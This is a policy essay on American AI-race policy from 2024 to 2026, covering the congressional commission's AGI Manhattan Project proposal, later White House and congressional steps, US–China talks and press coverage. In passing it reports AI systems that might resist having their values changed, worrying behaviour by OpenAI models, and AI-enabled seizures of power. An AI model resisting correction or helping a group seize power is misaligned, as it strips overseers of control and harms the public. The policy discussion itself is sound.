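The result depends on whether China slows down when the United States does. ChinaTalk gives reasons to think China would slow at least somewhat, since Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. The author thinks they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Limits on computing power would also slow American companies less than one might expect, because each step up in ability takes several times the computing power of the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its chips loses only about a third of a step. The author concludes that restrictions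 on computing power or on automated research would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

Another policy would let companies keep building new models but require longer safety tests before release. ChinaTalk's author thinks this would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese developers learn from those models and would also have to wait for them. But it would not slow progress inside the companies, where Amodei expects the danger from recursive self-improvement to arise.

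If Chinese progress does depend this much on American progress, every American advance that leaks or that others can imitate also speeds up China, a drawback that advocates of racing seldom consider. The United States could then pull away by going faster only if it had better security or China were short of chips.

Critics of Amodei's essay concentrated on what he said about China. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agreed that the United States could not simply stop, but asked what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other had more robots in its factories. Bauschard also accused Amodei of fearing that AI would escape human control and then assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. This is partly unfair, since Amodei allows, in the passage Bauschard quotes, that Chinese projects might fail to control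 their systems. Shultz made the stronger objection that Amodei offered no evidence that Chinese developers cared less about alignment. Shultz added that OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its own models.

Combining restraint at home with tighter controls abroad also did little to reassure Beijing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal an attempt to blunt China's progress and compared it to a club whose founders had written the rules before announcing the guest list. It still called for cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone. The newspaper's view of a foreign rival is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but it shows how easily a government could see a slowdown limited by the lead as another way of racing.

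### One project or several

Aschenbrenner had wanted to merge the leading American efforts partly because competing companies rush each other and partly because he thought only a government could protect the results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support his premise about security, citing *America's Superintelligence Project* and other work for the claim that companies cannot currently prevent a state from stealing their models.

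Having several companies also gives spies more chances to steal a leading model. If each of five companies had a 30 percent chance of losing its best model to spies, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 83 percent. A single project with equally good security would face a 30 percent chance, and better security should lower it. However, foreign intelligence agencies could concentrate on that one project, and a theft there would be worse than the theft of the fifth-best company's model because the spies would get everything.

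By the same arithmetic, a single project is more likely to hold back a dangerous system. If five companies each independently had a 90 percent chance of holding one back, all five would do so only 59 percent of the time. A single director with the same caution would do so 90 percent of the time. This is the best argument for centralisation, but it assumes that separate companies would be uncoordinated. Amodei's plan would keep the companies separate but subject them to common limits and resident evaluators. He concedes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs the government's support. A government able to merge the companies could presumably give them that support instead.

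Merging the American companies into one state project would end only the domestic race. The director of a project set up to beat China would still have to worry about China, and would have more reason to worry than a chief executive whose main fear is losing customers. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, such a project would be racing from the start. Whether it hurried less than five competing companies would depend on the size of its lead and on its orders.

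Separate companies can also push each other towards caution. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of them because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. It needs at least two employers, because a researcher who objected to the methods of a single national project would have no competitor to join.

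Former staff can also speak publicly. Shultz notes that four days before Amodei published his September essay, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had drawn wide attention with posts warning that AI development was accelerating dangerously. The public would probably not have heard from him under the strict security that Aschenbrenner proposed for a state project.

The objection about power applies to companies and governments alike. Kumari reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named two great risks of AI: loss of control and the concentration of power in one person or company. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat misuse of an obedient AI as a catastrophe in its own right. They cite *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Having several developers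 of similar strength offers some protection, because an AI that helped one group seize power would face others about as capable. Merging the developers would remove that protection and leave Congress, the courts and the project's own staff to prevent a seizure of power. Secrecy would make theft harder, but it would also make it harder for them to oversee the project.

Centralisation could do most harm in relations with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had cited low government spending, mobile researchers and openly published models as signs that no race was under way. An American Manhattan Project would reverse all three, because Congress would fund it and its researchers would be confined to guarded sites and stop publishing. Chinese officials could then take its budget as evidence that the United States was racing.

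A single project could make an agreement with China easier in one respect, since inspectors would have fewer sites to watch and one government would be responsible for them all. Kumari reports that Amodei thinks any such agreement must either have strong verification or be narrow enough that cheating would not bring an overwhelming military advantage. He thinks a ban on certain dangerous uses is possible but a general limit on the speed of AI development would be much harder. However, a government that had built a secret site to win would have to open it to Chinese inspectors, and it would be less willing to do so the more valuable its lead was.

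## 2025 to 2026: what Washington did instead

By December 2026, neither Congress nor the president had publicly created the AGI programme that the commission proposed in 2024. The Trump administration talked about an AI race and compared its AI policy to the Manhattan Project, while private companies kept building the most advanced systems. The commission moved on to other proposals.

### The race language of 2025

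In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Wright was visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which began as a Manhattan Project site. His department also posted on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The department still runs laboratories that grew out of the wartime programme, which may be why it made the comparison.

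The White House published its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 measures, in July 2025. David Sacks, who coordinated it, said that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. This account comes from a hostile opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Sacks's goal is much broader than the commission's. A country could win his race by selling more chips, models and cloud services than its rival, even if the rival built the first AGI. The plan also could not fund a crash programme, because only Congress can appropriate money.

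Some advocates of competition with China also thought the administration was copying the wrong part of the Manhattan Project. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) attributed the project's success to talent and steady research funding, and warned that China was applying those lessons while America risked forgetting them. Szilard and Fermi, who helped start the project, were both immigrants.

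### The commission turns to quantum computing

In November 2025 the commission sent Congress 28 new recommendations. In the public text, it neither repeated nor withdrew its proposal for an AGI programme. Its main technology proposal was a national goal called "Quantum First". Breaking Defense put this proposal in its headline, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers, and a powerful enough one could break much of the encryption that protects communications today.

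The USCC wanted the United States to achieve an advantage in quantum computing by 2030 in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. It asked for better laboratories, an institute to develop quantum software, and "significant funding", though it did not name a sum. It did not ask for a DX rating or mention the Manhattan Project. The quantum goal is easier to check than the AGI goal the commission set in 2024, because engineers can test whether a quantum computer beats the best ordinary computer at a given task. The commission had defined AGI in two ways that set different standards.

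The commissioners were also more open about how much they knew. For this recommendation, they wrote, they presumed that China was racing to build a quantum computer capable of breaking codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work. In 2024 Jacob Helberg had presented a Chinese race to AGI as a fact, and Garrison Lovely had asked for the evidence. Stating a presumption is more honest, but the presumption is hard to test because any lack of evidence can be attributed to Chinese secrecy. Michael Kuiken had defended the AGI programme similarly, telling colleagues to assume that China could surprise them.

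One AI recommendation elsewhere on the list would have American companies rent advanced chips to China instead of selling them. A Chinese company could use chips above a set level of performance only through the cloud, after identity checks. The American side could then cut off a customer it suspected of military work, which it cannot do once the chips are in a Chinese data centre. The commissioners also wanted tracking technology in the chips.

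Another recommendation asks for a government-owned, contractor-run factory that could quickly switch between different kinds of drones. The Army used a similar arrangement for its bomb plants in the 1940s. So the commissioners were still willing to propose a state-owned facility, but for weapons that engineers already knew how to build.

It is unclear from the public text whether the commissioners had dropped the AGI programme altogether, because Recommendation 8 is classified. The public list describes it only as concerning "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* says that it covers AI, which is plausible but goes beyond the commission's own words. The recommendation could call for an AGI programme, or something as modest as an intelligence study.

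The commissioners did not explain the omission. They might have dropped AGI from the list because it was already in the headlines by the end of 2025. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken said that Congress deals with urgent problems while the commission looks for issues not yet in the headlines.

### The Genesis Mission

The administration came closest to the commission's idea in November 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14363, launching the Genesis Mission, a national campaign to use AI to speed up scientific discovery. The order describes the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", a phrase that a commentary in the South China Morning Post (2025) called compelling but misleading. The order sets up a federal AI platform and directs agencies to share decades of taxpayer-funded scientific data. It also provides for partnerships with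 companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI*.

Genesis uses AI as a tool, whereas the wartime scientists were trying to build the bomb itself. A chemist might use the platform to search thousands of old experiments for a better battery material, and finding one would be a success whether or not the AI was generally intelligent. Genesis could also lead to better AI, since the companies would gain scientific data and government customers, but the order's stated purpose does not require AGI.

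Genesis is also funded differently. It is "subject to available appropriations", so agencies have to pay for it out of whatever Congress gives them. CAFE points out that the Apollo programme was backed by several acts of Congress, and asks whether a president can create something on the scale of the Manhattan Project by executive order alone. Genesis did not give companies the security of the multiyear contracts the commission had recommended, and a later president could revoke the order.

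The partnerships bring together the government and many of the companies that the commission wanted under contract, so Congress could build a larger programme on Genesis.

Li Yan directs a technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked research body in Beijing. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) argued that the Manhattan Project succeeded under particular historical conditions, and that concentrating resources on a single breakthrough does not suit AI. Critics of an American AGI project had worried that China would take it as proof of a race. Li's article is limited evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, but it suggests that the Manhattan Project label alone does not have that effect.

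### Selling chips to the rival

In December 2025, a month after the Genesis order, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent had approval for 150,000, about three times the number DeepSeek reportedly had when it released R1. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

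These approvals are hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind a Manhattan Project. A government that expected the first AGI to decide the balance of military power would have little reason to license this much computing power to its only serious rival. Supporters can argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware, but that makes much more sense in a long commercial rivalry than in a race that one side is about to win permanently.

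The administration was willing to intervene in AI companies in other ways. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Lau and colleagues report that the episode strengthened a push in both parties for tighter chip controls. Trump had used his personal influence over who ran Nvidia, which is very different from the government directing its research.

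### Reviews, an accord and a task force

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking some AI companies to let the government review powerful new models 30 days before release. It was a reduced version of an order planned for May, according to the editors' introduction to Ferguson (2026), *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*. Such a review can show officials what a finished model can do, but it does not let them decide what a company builds, and it comes too late to prevent an accident during development.

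That September, after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether it should. He replied, "Whoever wins AI wins." A day later he said that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president, and Vance compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse, according to Common Dreams.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Aschenbrenner had predicted that the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their work under the government, but these companies agreed to audits and remained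 competitors.

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). Clayton's office coordinates intelligence agencies, which study foreign programmes and do not build large AI models. He is well placed to find out whether China has a state AGI project, which the commission did not ask anyone to investigate in 2024. His appointment does not by itself provide the money or contracts the commission wanted.

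### The commission's report of November 2026

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026. By then Randall Schriver was the chair and Michael Kuiken the vice chair. They were the two commissioners who had defended the AGI programme to Axios, and Kuiken had proposed it, so a change of leadership does not explain the commission's change of subject. One of the report's ten chapters covers China's attempt to control the whole AI industry "from wafer to weights", meaning from chip manufacturing to finished models.

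Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes the main proposals among the 30 recommendations, and an AGI programme is not one of them. A journalist summarising the AI proposals would be unlikely to leave out a crash programme, though a minor provision could have gone unmentioned. According to Radio Free Asia, the commission asked for:

- independent security assessments and time-limited permits before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models, whose weights are free to download, in critical infrastructure, in national security work or with sensitive personal data;
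- a change to export law under which companies selling advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not take manufacturing capacity needed in the United States;
- a national data initiative, with consent rules for the sale of personal information and a ban on sending sensitive data to people under Chinese jurisdiction.

The second proposal would partly make up for the DX rating's inability to reach factories in Taiwan, because it would apply to the American company selling the chips. If Nvidia had too little capacity at its Taiwanese manufacturer to supply everyone, it could not certify sales to China that left American buyers short. But the rule would favour American customers in general, not a particular government project.

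None of the commission's 2024 recommendations dealt with AI safety. The 2026 assessments cover the security risks of Chinese models, particularly data theft and cyberattacks, but they would not help an American company that lost control of its own system.

The commissioners thought the United States still had a large lead over China in computing power, mainly because of American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. They found that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon lagged behind Nvidia and AMD, that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that Chinese companies had gained remote access to Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule to block that access.

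The finding about the military is more recent than the 2020 contracts the commission relied on in 2024. It shows that the Chinese army wants better AI, but not that the state is racing to build AGI. If export controls explain most of the American lead, as the commission believes, tightening them is a much cheaper way to protect that lead than a crash programme.

### How the steps compare with the 2024 proposal

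| Step | Funding | Priority for supplies | Role of the state | Is AGI the stated goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, November 2024 | New money, through multiyear contracts | DX rating | Contracts with AI companies; the executive works out the details | Yes |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No power to appropriate | None reported | More than 90 separate measures | No: leadership in AI generally |
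| Commission's "Quantum First", November 2025 | "Significant", with no sum | None | A federal goal, laboratories and a software institute | No: quantum computing |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Existing budgets | None reported | A federal platform and company partnerships | No: scientific discovery |
| Review of new models, June 2026 | None reported | None reported | Asks companies for access 30 days before release | No |
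| White House accord, September 2026 | None reported | None reported | Voluntary controls and outside audits | No: controls on companies |
| Commission's report, November 2026 | No AGI fund reported | American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones | Conditions on exports and on Chinese models | None reported |

Genesis resembles the proposal mainly in how it involves companies. Like the proposal, the chip rule proposed in 2026 would give some buyers priority over others. A secret programme could exist alongside these public steps, but it would need researchers and a great deal of computing power. Most of both remained with companies that were publicly competing with each other.

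### Criticism of the analogy

On the day of the accord, Rebecca Gibbons argued in the online journal War on the Rocks that nuclear analogies, including the Manhattan Project, were leading AI policy astray. She wants the government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, whereas the Manhattan Project is a model for moving fast.

In the United States, only the president can order the launch of nuclear weapons. Gibbons compares the president with the heads of AI companies, who decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She finds the analogy useful up to this point because it shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

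A nuclear weapon does its damage when a government uses it, but the damage from a released AI model comes later and depends on what its users do, such as designing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. AI companies also earn money by releasing their models to the public, which nuclear states do not do with warheads. A programme that copied the Manhattan Project's secrecy might protect a model from spies, but it would not prevent the misuse of similar models that companies had already put on sale.

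Her comparison also weakens one of Aschenbrenner's arguments for a state project, that elections, courts and the armed forces would restrain a government that held superintelligence. The American president alone can decide to use nuclear weapons, and a court could not intervene in the minutes available. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use them first, that most Americans are uneasy about the present policy, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. An AGI project could also require more than one person to decide, but Congress would have to impose that rule, and the commission had not proposed one.

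The historian Niall Ferguson had defended the nuclear comparison that June. He describes two barely controlled races, one among about five American companies and the other between the United States and China, and argues that AI needs the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. He cites Henry Kissinger's 1957 book on nuclear strategy, which argued that a threat to use strategic nuclear weapons was not credible because carrying it out risked Armageddon. Ferguson's argument is a reasonable reply to Gibbons, since it shows that the comparison can also lead to restraint. But he draws his lesson from the decades after both superpowers had the bomb, whereas the Manhattan Project was an attempt to build a weapon that nobody had.

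Adam Tooze, an economic historian, objected to the analogy for a different reason in a Financial Times column on 2 October 2026. In *Against historic normalization*, a newsletter post about the column, Tooze (2026) says that people facing an uncertain future look for a historical parallel and tend to choose one with a reassuring ending. He says they talk more about the Manhattan Project, which helped to win a war, than about Hiroshima.

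Tooze thinks the Manhattan Project and the AI race differ mainly in who pays and who decides. In a column that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, he describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state-run industrial policy that opened an era of government-funded science. Technology companies first paid for the AI race with their own cash, then increasingly turned to Wall Street. The leading figures are businessmen with large conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential danger, people immediately suspected them of seeking regulations that would protect their companies from competitors.

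Private finance also makes stopping harder. Tooze repeats a colleague's observation that stopping the AI boom might cause a stock market crash, which winding down the Manhattan Project would not have done. In the earlier example of a president deciding whether to race, holding back was the better choice once the chance of successful sabotage exceeded 20 percent. If a crash halved the value of holding back, that threshold would rise to 60 percent.

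One reader replied that we can still explain a new situation by closely tracing how it arose from earlier ones. Tooze's column gives this reply some support. It cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed so the money would continue. Businesses that profit from fear of a rival are therefore not new, although the contractors depended on Congress for their money and AI companies can also raise it from investors.

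Tooze's account could even support the commission's programme. If commercial pressure makes the race dangerous, the government could remove some of that pressure by paying for the work and setting its pace. But the commission's plan would have left the work with the same companies under contract, and given them public money on top of their private investment.

### Talks with Beijing

A few days before the accord, the administration had opened talks with China, the country it said it was racing. On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Katzke and Futerman had recommended starting with talks of this kind. If AI agents run by an American company accidentally broke into Chinese networks,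 for example, Washington could use the incident channel to explain that it had not ordered the attack, before Beijing decided how to respond.

The two governments described the dialogue differently. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The wording may matter later because Katzke and Futerman's case for verification applies to superintelligence, not AI in general. Neither the dialogue nor the channel commits either country to build less.

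The next exchange was due by November. Trump flew to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit, and Radio Free Asia reported on 18 November that Xi had met him at the airport. The visit kept the two leaders in direct contact, but Xi's welcome is not evidence of progress on AI. The same day in Washington, the commission published its findings on the Chinese military's search for Nvidia chips.

### A Democratic Congress

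The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues describe Democratic plans that are mostly for investigation and regulation. Democrats want to examine Nvidia's dealings with the administration, chip exports to China, and how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

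Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. According to Politico, her new version would require companies to report more incidents and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project to do that work in secure facilities, while Trahan would leave it with the companies and let outsiders inspect it. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

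Democrats have not settled who in Congress will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer remained Democratic leader despite a challenge from Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer, the incoming majority leader, had appointed Kuiken, who first proposed the AGI programme, to the commission. None of the plans that Lau and colleagues report would revive the programme.

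Both parties still strongly want to stay ahead of China. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety wants to limit the technology's dangers without giving up American leadership. House leaders from both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, also wants to protect the American lead, and calls for a bipartisan commission, like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001, to work out the government's role.

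Trump will still be president, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, more seats than Democrats have in either. They can hold hearings and demand documents without his agreement, but they would need many Republican votes to pass mandatory audits or a chip ban over his objection.

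## How news outlets reported the dispute

The commission's proposal for an AGI programme took up less than a page of a 793-page report, so most people who heard of it probably did so through the news. A hand-picked sample of nine news stories from November 2024 to February 2025 contains very little argument against the proposal. In March 2025, a former chief executive of Google publicly opposed an American Manhattan Project, and headlines reported the objection.

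### The first stories

Reuters reported the proposal on the day the commission published it. The story quoted one person, the commissioner Jacob Helberg, and did not question his statement that China was racing towards AGI. It did give readers some reason for caution by identifying Helberg as an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir and describing the commission as known for hawkish proposals. ThePrint, an Indian news site, ran the story automatically from the Reuters feed. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, posted a shortened version, Martina and Tong's *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (2024). The Reuters story did not mention that Helberg was a fellow of the think tank.

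Other outlets attributed the proposal to the wrong people. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* correctly names a commission in its first sentence, but its headline suggests that Congress had acted. Valverde (2024) repeated the mistake in the text of *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development* in Mexico Business News, writing that Congress "is considering" the programme. The Washington Times (2024) described a "congressionally chartered panel", although the web address of its story attributes the push to lawmakers. AI News' *Manhattan Project 2.0* (2024) attributes the proposal to the whole country, with "US eyes AGI breakthrough" in the headline.

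Congress created the commission, so "congressional commission" is accurate, but an editor short of space may mistakenly shorten it to "Congress". *The New Cold War* (Snider, 2024), an InformationWeek article, correctly used "US Urged" in its headline but then called the commission a "bi-partisan US congressional group", which sounds like a group of elected members. *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024), on the trade site eWeek, avoided the problem by crediting the report itself. It also warned readers that the commission was known for "rather extreme policies" on competing with China.

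| Outlet | Date | Who is acting, by the headline | Critic of the proposal quoted? | Loss of control or escalation raised? | Evidence on China questioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, Tong | 19 November 2024 | "US government commission" | No | No | No |
| InformationWeek, Snider | 21 November 2024 | Not named ("US Urged") | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| The Washington Times | 26 November 2024 | "Lawmakers", in the web address | No | Loss of control | No |
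| Mexico Business News, Valverde | 26 November 2024 | "US Congress" | No | No | No |
| eWeek, Rinko | 13 December 2024 | "Bipartisan Report" | No | No | No |
| AI News | 23 December 2024 | "US" | No | No | No |
| The Decoder | Undated | "US Congress" | No | No | No |
| MeriTalk | Undated | "Congressional advisory body", in the opening line | No | No | No |
| Axios | 4 February 2025 | A commission that advises Congress, in the opening line | No | Loss of control | No |

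The sample of nine stories is too small, and leans too far towards trade publications, to show how often reporters in general left out the objections. Still, a reader could go through several of them without learning that anyone opposed the proposal. Reuters may have lacked time to include objections, since Garrison Lovely's rebuttal came out the same day, but the writers at eWeek and AI News had several weeks. AI News did express its own doubts, noting that more money might not bring AGI quickly and that limits on technology transfer could harm research in both countries.

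The Washington Times gave the most space to the dangers of AI. Its reporter recalled an interview from that April with Edmon Begoli, who directs an AI security centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Begoli worried about a system "so good at doing what it does, it can hurt us because it's misaligned". The story also mentioned the fear of human extinction voiced by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the view of Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, that people who make AI systems seem human are selling "cheap snake oil". None of the three was responding to the commission, which reported seven months after Begoli's interview. The story left out the argument that a race could make AI more dangerous. The only person it quoted on the programme was the commissioner Michael Kuiken, who said that a Chinese lead would leave the United States at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage".

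Axios asked two commissioners how they had weighed the risk that the programme would lead to a loss of control, and whether a race towards AGI needed more regulation. These were also the critics' questions, but only the commissioners were there to answer them. Axios did not ask what evidence they had that China was running its own programme, and in its question about DeepSeek it treated China's advance as a reason for urgency.

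Some stories went beyond what the commission had written, presenting an advisory body's short proposal as a finding about China and a plan before Congress. Valverde presented all ten of the commission's highlighted recommendations as ways to lead in AGI, although one concerned the recall of dangerous consumer products and another concerned tariffs on small parcels. Valverde also wrote that China had made significant progress in AGI development, but the commission's section on Chinese AI never uses the term AGI. According to Valverde, the commission argued in its report that whoever mastered AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, but Lovely had found AGI mentioned only in the passages recommending an American effort.

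The Washington Times and MeriTalk both misquoted the commission's definition of AGI, writing "usurp" instead of "surpass". Two reporters are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so both probably copied an earlier version of the commission's text.

### A former Google chief against the Manhattan Project

Eric Schmidt's name drew much of the attention that *Superintelligence Strategy* received. Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang released the paper on 5 March 2025. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety lists a podcast interview, three news stories and an opinion article in Time on that day and the next. TechCrunch's headline, which Slashdot reused for *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* (2025), names only Schmidt, as does Fortune's headline, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* (Nolan, 2025). Gizmodo called the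 paper the "Schmidt and Wang paper", leaving out Hendrycks, its first author.

TechCrunch, Fortune and the news site Semafor led with the paper's rejection of a Manhattan Project rather than its prediction of sabotage. TechCrunch also gave the paper's reason near the top, that a bid for exclusive control could provoke a Chinese cyberattack. Fortune mentioned MAIM only at the end of its story. The next day, Fortune's newsletter covered the paper again in Nusca (2025), *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*.

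Other outlets gave the sabotage more prominence. Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)* puts it in the headline and mentions the rejected Manhattan Project just below. McKay's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, for the technology site Maginative, mentions the Manhattan Project only near the end. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* focuses on deterrence and a long interview with Hendrycks. It never mentions that the authors opposed an American project, and it compares them to "the atomic scientists of the Manhattan Project" because both groups asked officials to prepare for the worst.

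The Washington Times (2025) based its story on an interview with Hendrycks on 21 March and focused on a new Cold War and AI systems that might resist having their values changed. It did not mention the Manhattan Project or sabotage, and it described the paper's proposal only as a "deterrence strategy", without saying what the deterrent was.

The choice of lead affected how radical the paper seemed. Readers of Fortune could think the paper opposed competition, since Nolan wrote that it favored broadly distributed research and collaboration over a race to outdo rivals. But Hendrycks expected companies to keep moving as fast as they could, and the paper called for America to compete hard in chips and drones. Readers of Gizmodo or Maginative would have learned about the cyberattacks, but might have missed that the paper presented the threat of attack as a reason for the United States to hold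 back.

Hendrycks and Schmidt contributed to the confusion. Their opinion article for Time, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, asks readers to imagine China on the verge of superintelligence and says the United States might threaten its data centres, but it never mentions the commission or the case against a Manhattan Project. It appeared in print as *A Cold War Model for AI* (Hendrycks and Schmidt, 2025). Three weeks after the release, Hendrycks made the case against a Manhattan Project in The Economist, in a piece that his organisation lists as *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI* (Center for AI Safety, 2025). Someone who read only one of the articles would have missed either the plan for deterring China or the warning to Washington.

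TechCrunch also blurred the paper's terms by describing AI with "superhuman" intelligence as "also known as AGI". The commission had made a similar mistake in its definition of AGI. The paper objects to a bid for superintelligence but wants ordinary competition to continue. Treating AGI and superintelligence as the same thing makes critics of a race for superintelligence seem to oppose nearly all advanced AI.

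Some news coverage also made a state project look closer than it was, partly by repeating the idea that Congress was already considering one. Nolan wrote that American policymakers were considering a large, state-funded AI project, and Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reported that "congressional policymakers" were considering it, citing the commission's proposal. Axios had reported a month earlier that Congress was largely occupied with a budget bill and that the commissioners were still circulating their report. Nolan also wrote that the Trump administration had announced a $500 billion investment in Stargate, but did not explain that the money was to come from private investors.

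Among these outlets, only Semafor reported expert objections alongside the paper. It said that RAND researchers found the paper's assumptions optimistic, because cloud computing makes it unlikely that a programme would depend on a few sites an attacker could knock out. McKay made a similar point without citing anyone, writing that AI research is harder to track than a nuclear arsenal. Semafor also described letters in which AI companies asked the administration for help against China. OpenAI warned that the race, which Schmidt and his co-authors wanted to limit, would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones could not use copyrighted work.

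Gizmodo was the outlet most sceptical of Schmidt and Wang themselves. It pointed out that Schmidt's company White Stork was building autonomous drones and that Wang's Scale AI had just signed a contract with the Department of Defense. These ties are worth reporting, but they cast doubt on only some of the paper's advice. Both men might profit from its call for more American drones and military AI, but it is harder to see how they would profit from opposing a huge government programme that would need contractors. Gizmodo also doubted that superintelligence was near, because the best models of the time still made serious mistakes. That doubt would equally weaken the case for the commission's programme and for the deterrence meant to replace it.

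### Where the fuller rebuttals appeared

News stories gave the argument only a sentence or two. The complete versions appeared elsewhere, often where few people outside the field would see them. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* is the newsletter version of Lovely's article, with a subheading that the commission had relied on "threadbare evidence". Lovely also posted it on the forum LessWrong, and added a long reply from a reader to the newsletter version. Nearly two years later, Rendall and colleagues cited the forum post in their paper on the risks of a race. As far as the sampled stories show, the argument did not reach academic writing through news coverage.

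*Superintelligence Strategy* got a similar response from a specialist audience. In his newsletter essay *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi accepted the premise that Gizmodo had doubted. He argued that even people who saw no risk to humanity should recognise that superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone not building it. Katzke and Futerman argued in a paper, and then in AI Frontiers, that the two countries face a trust dilemma. None of the general news stories compared here set out that claim, which takes a page or more to explain. Reports on new policy papers rarely have that much space.

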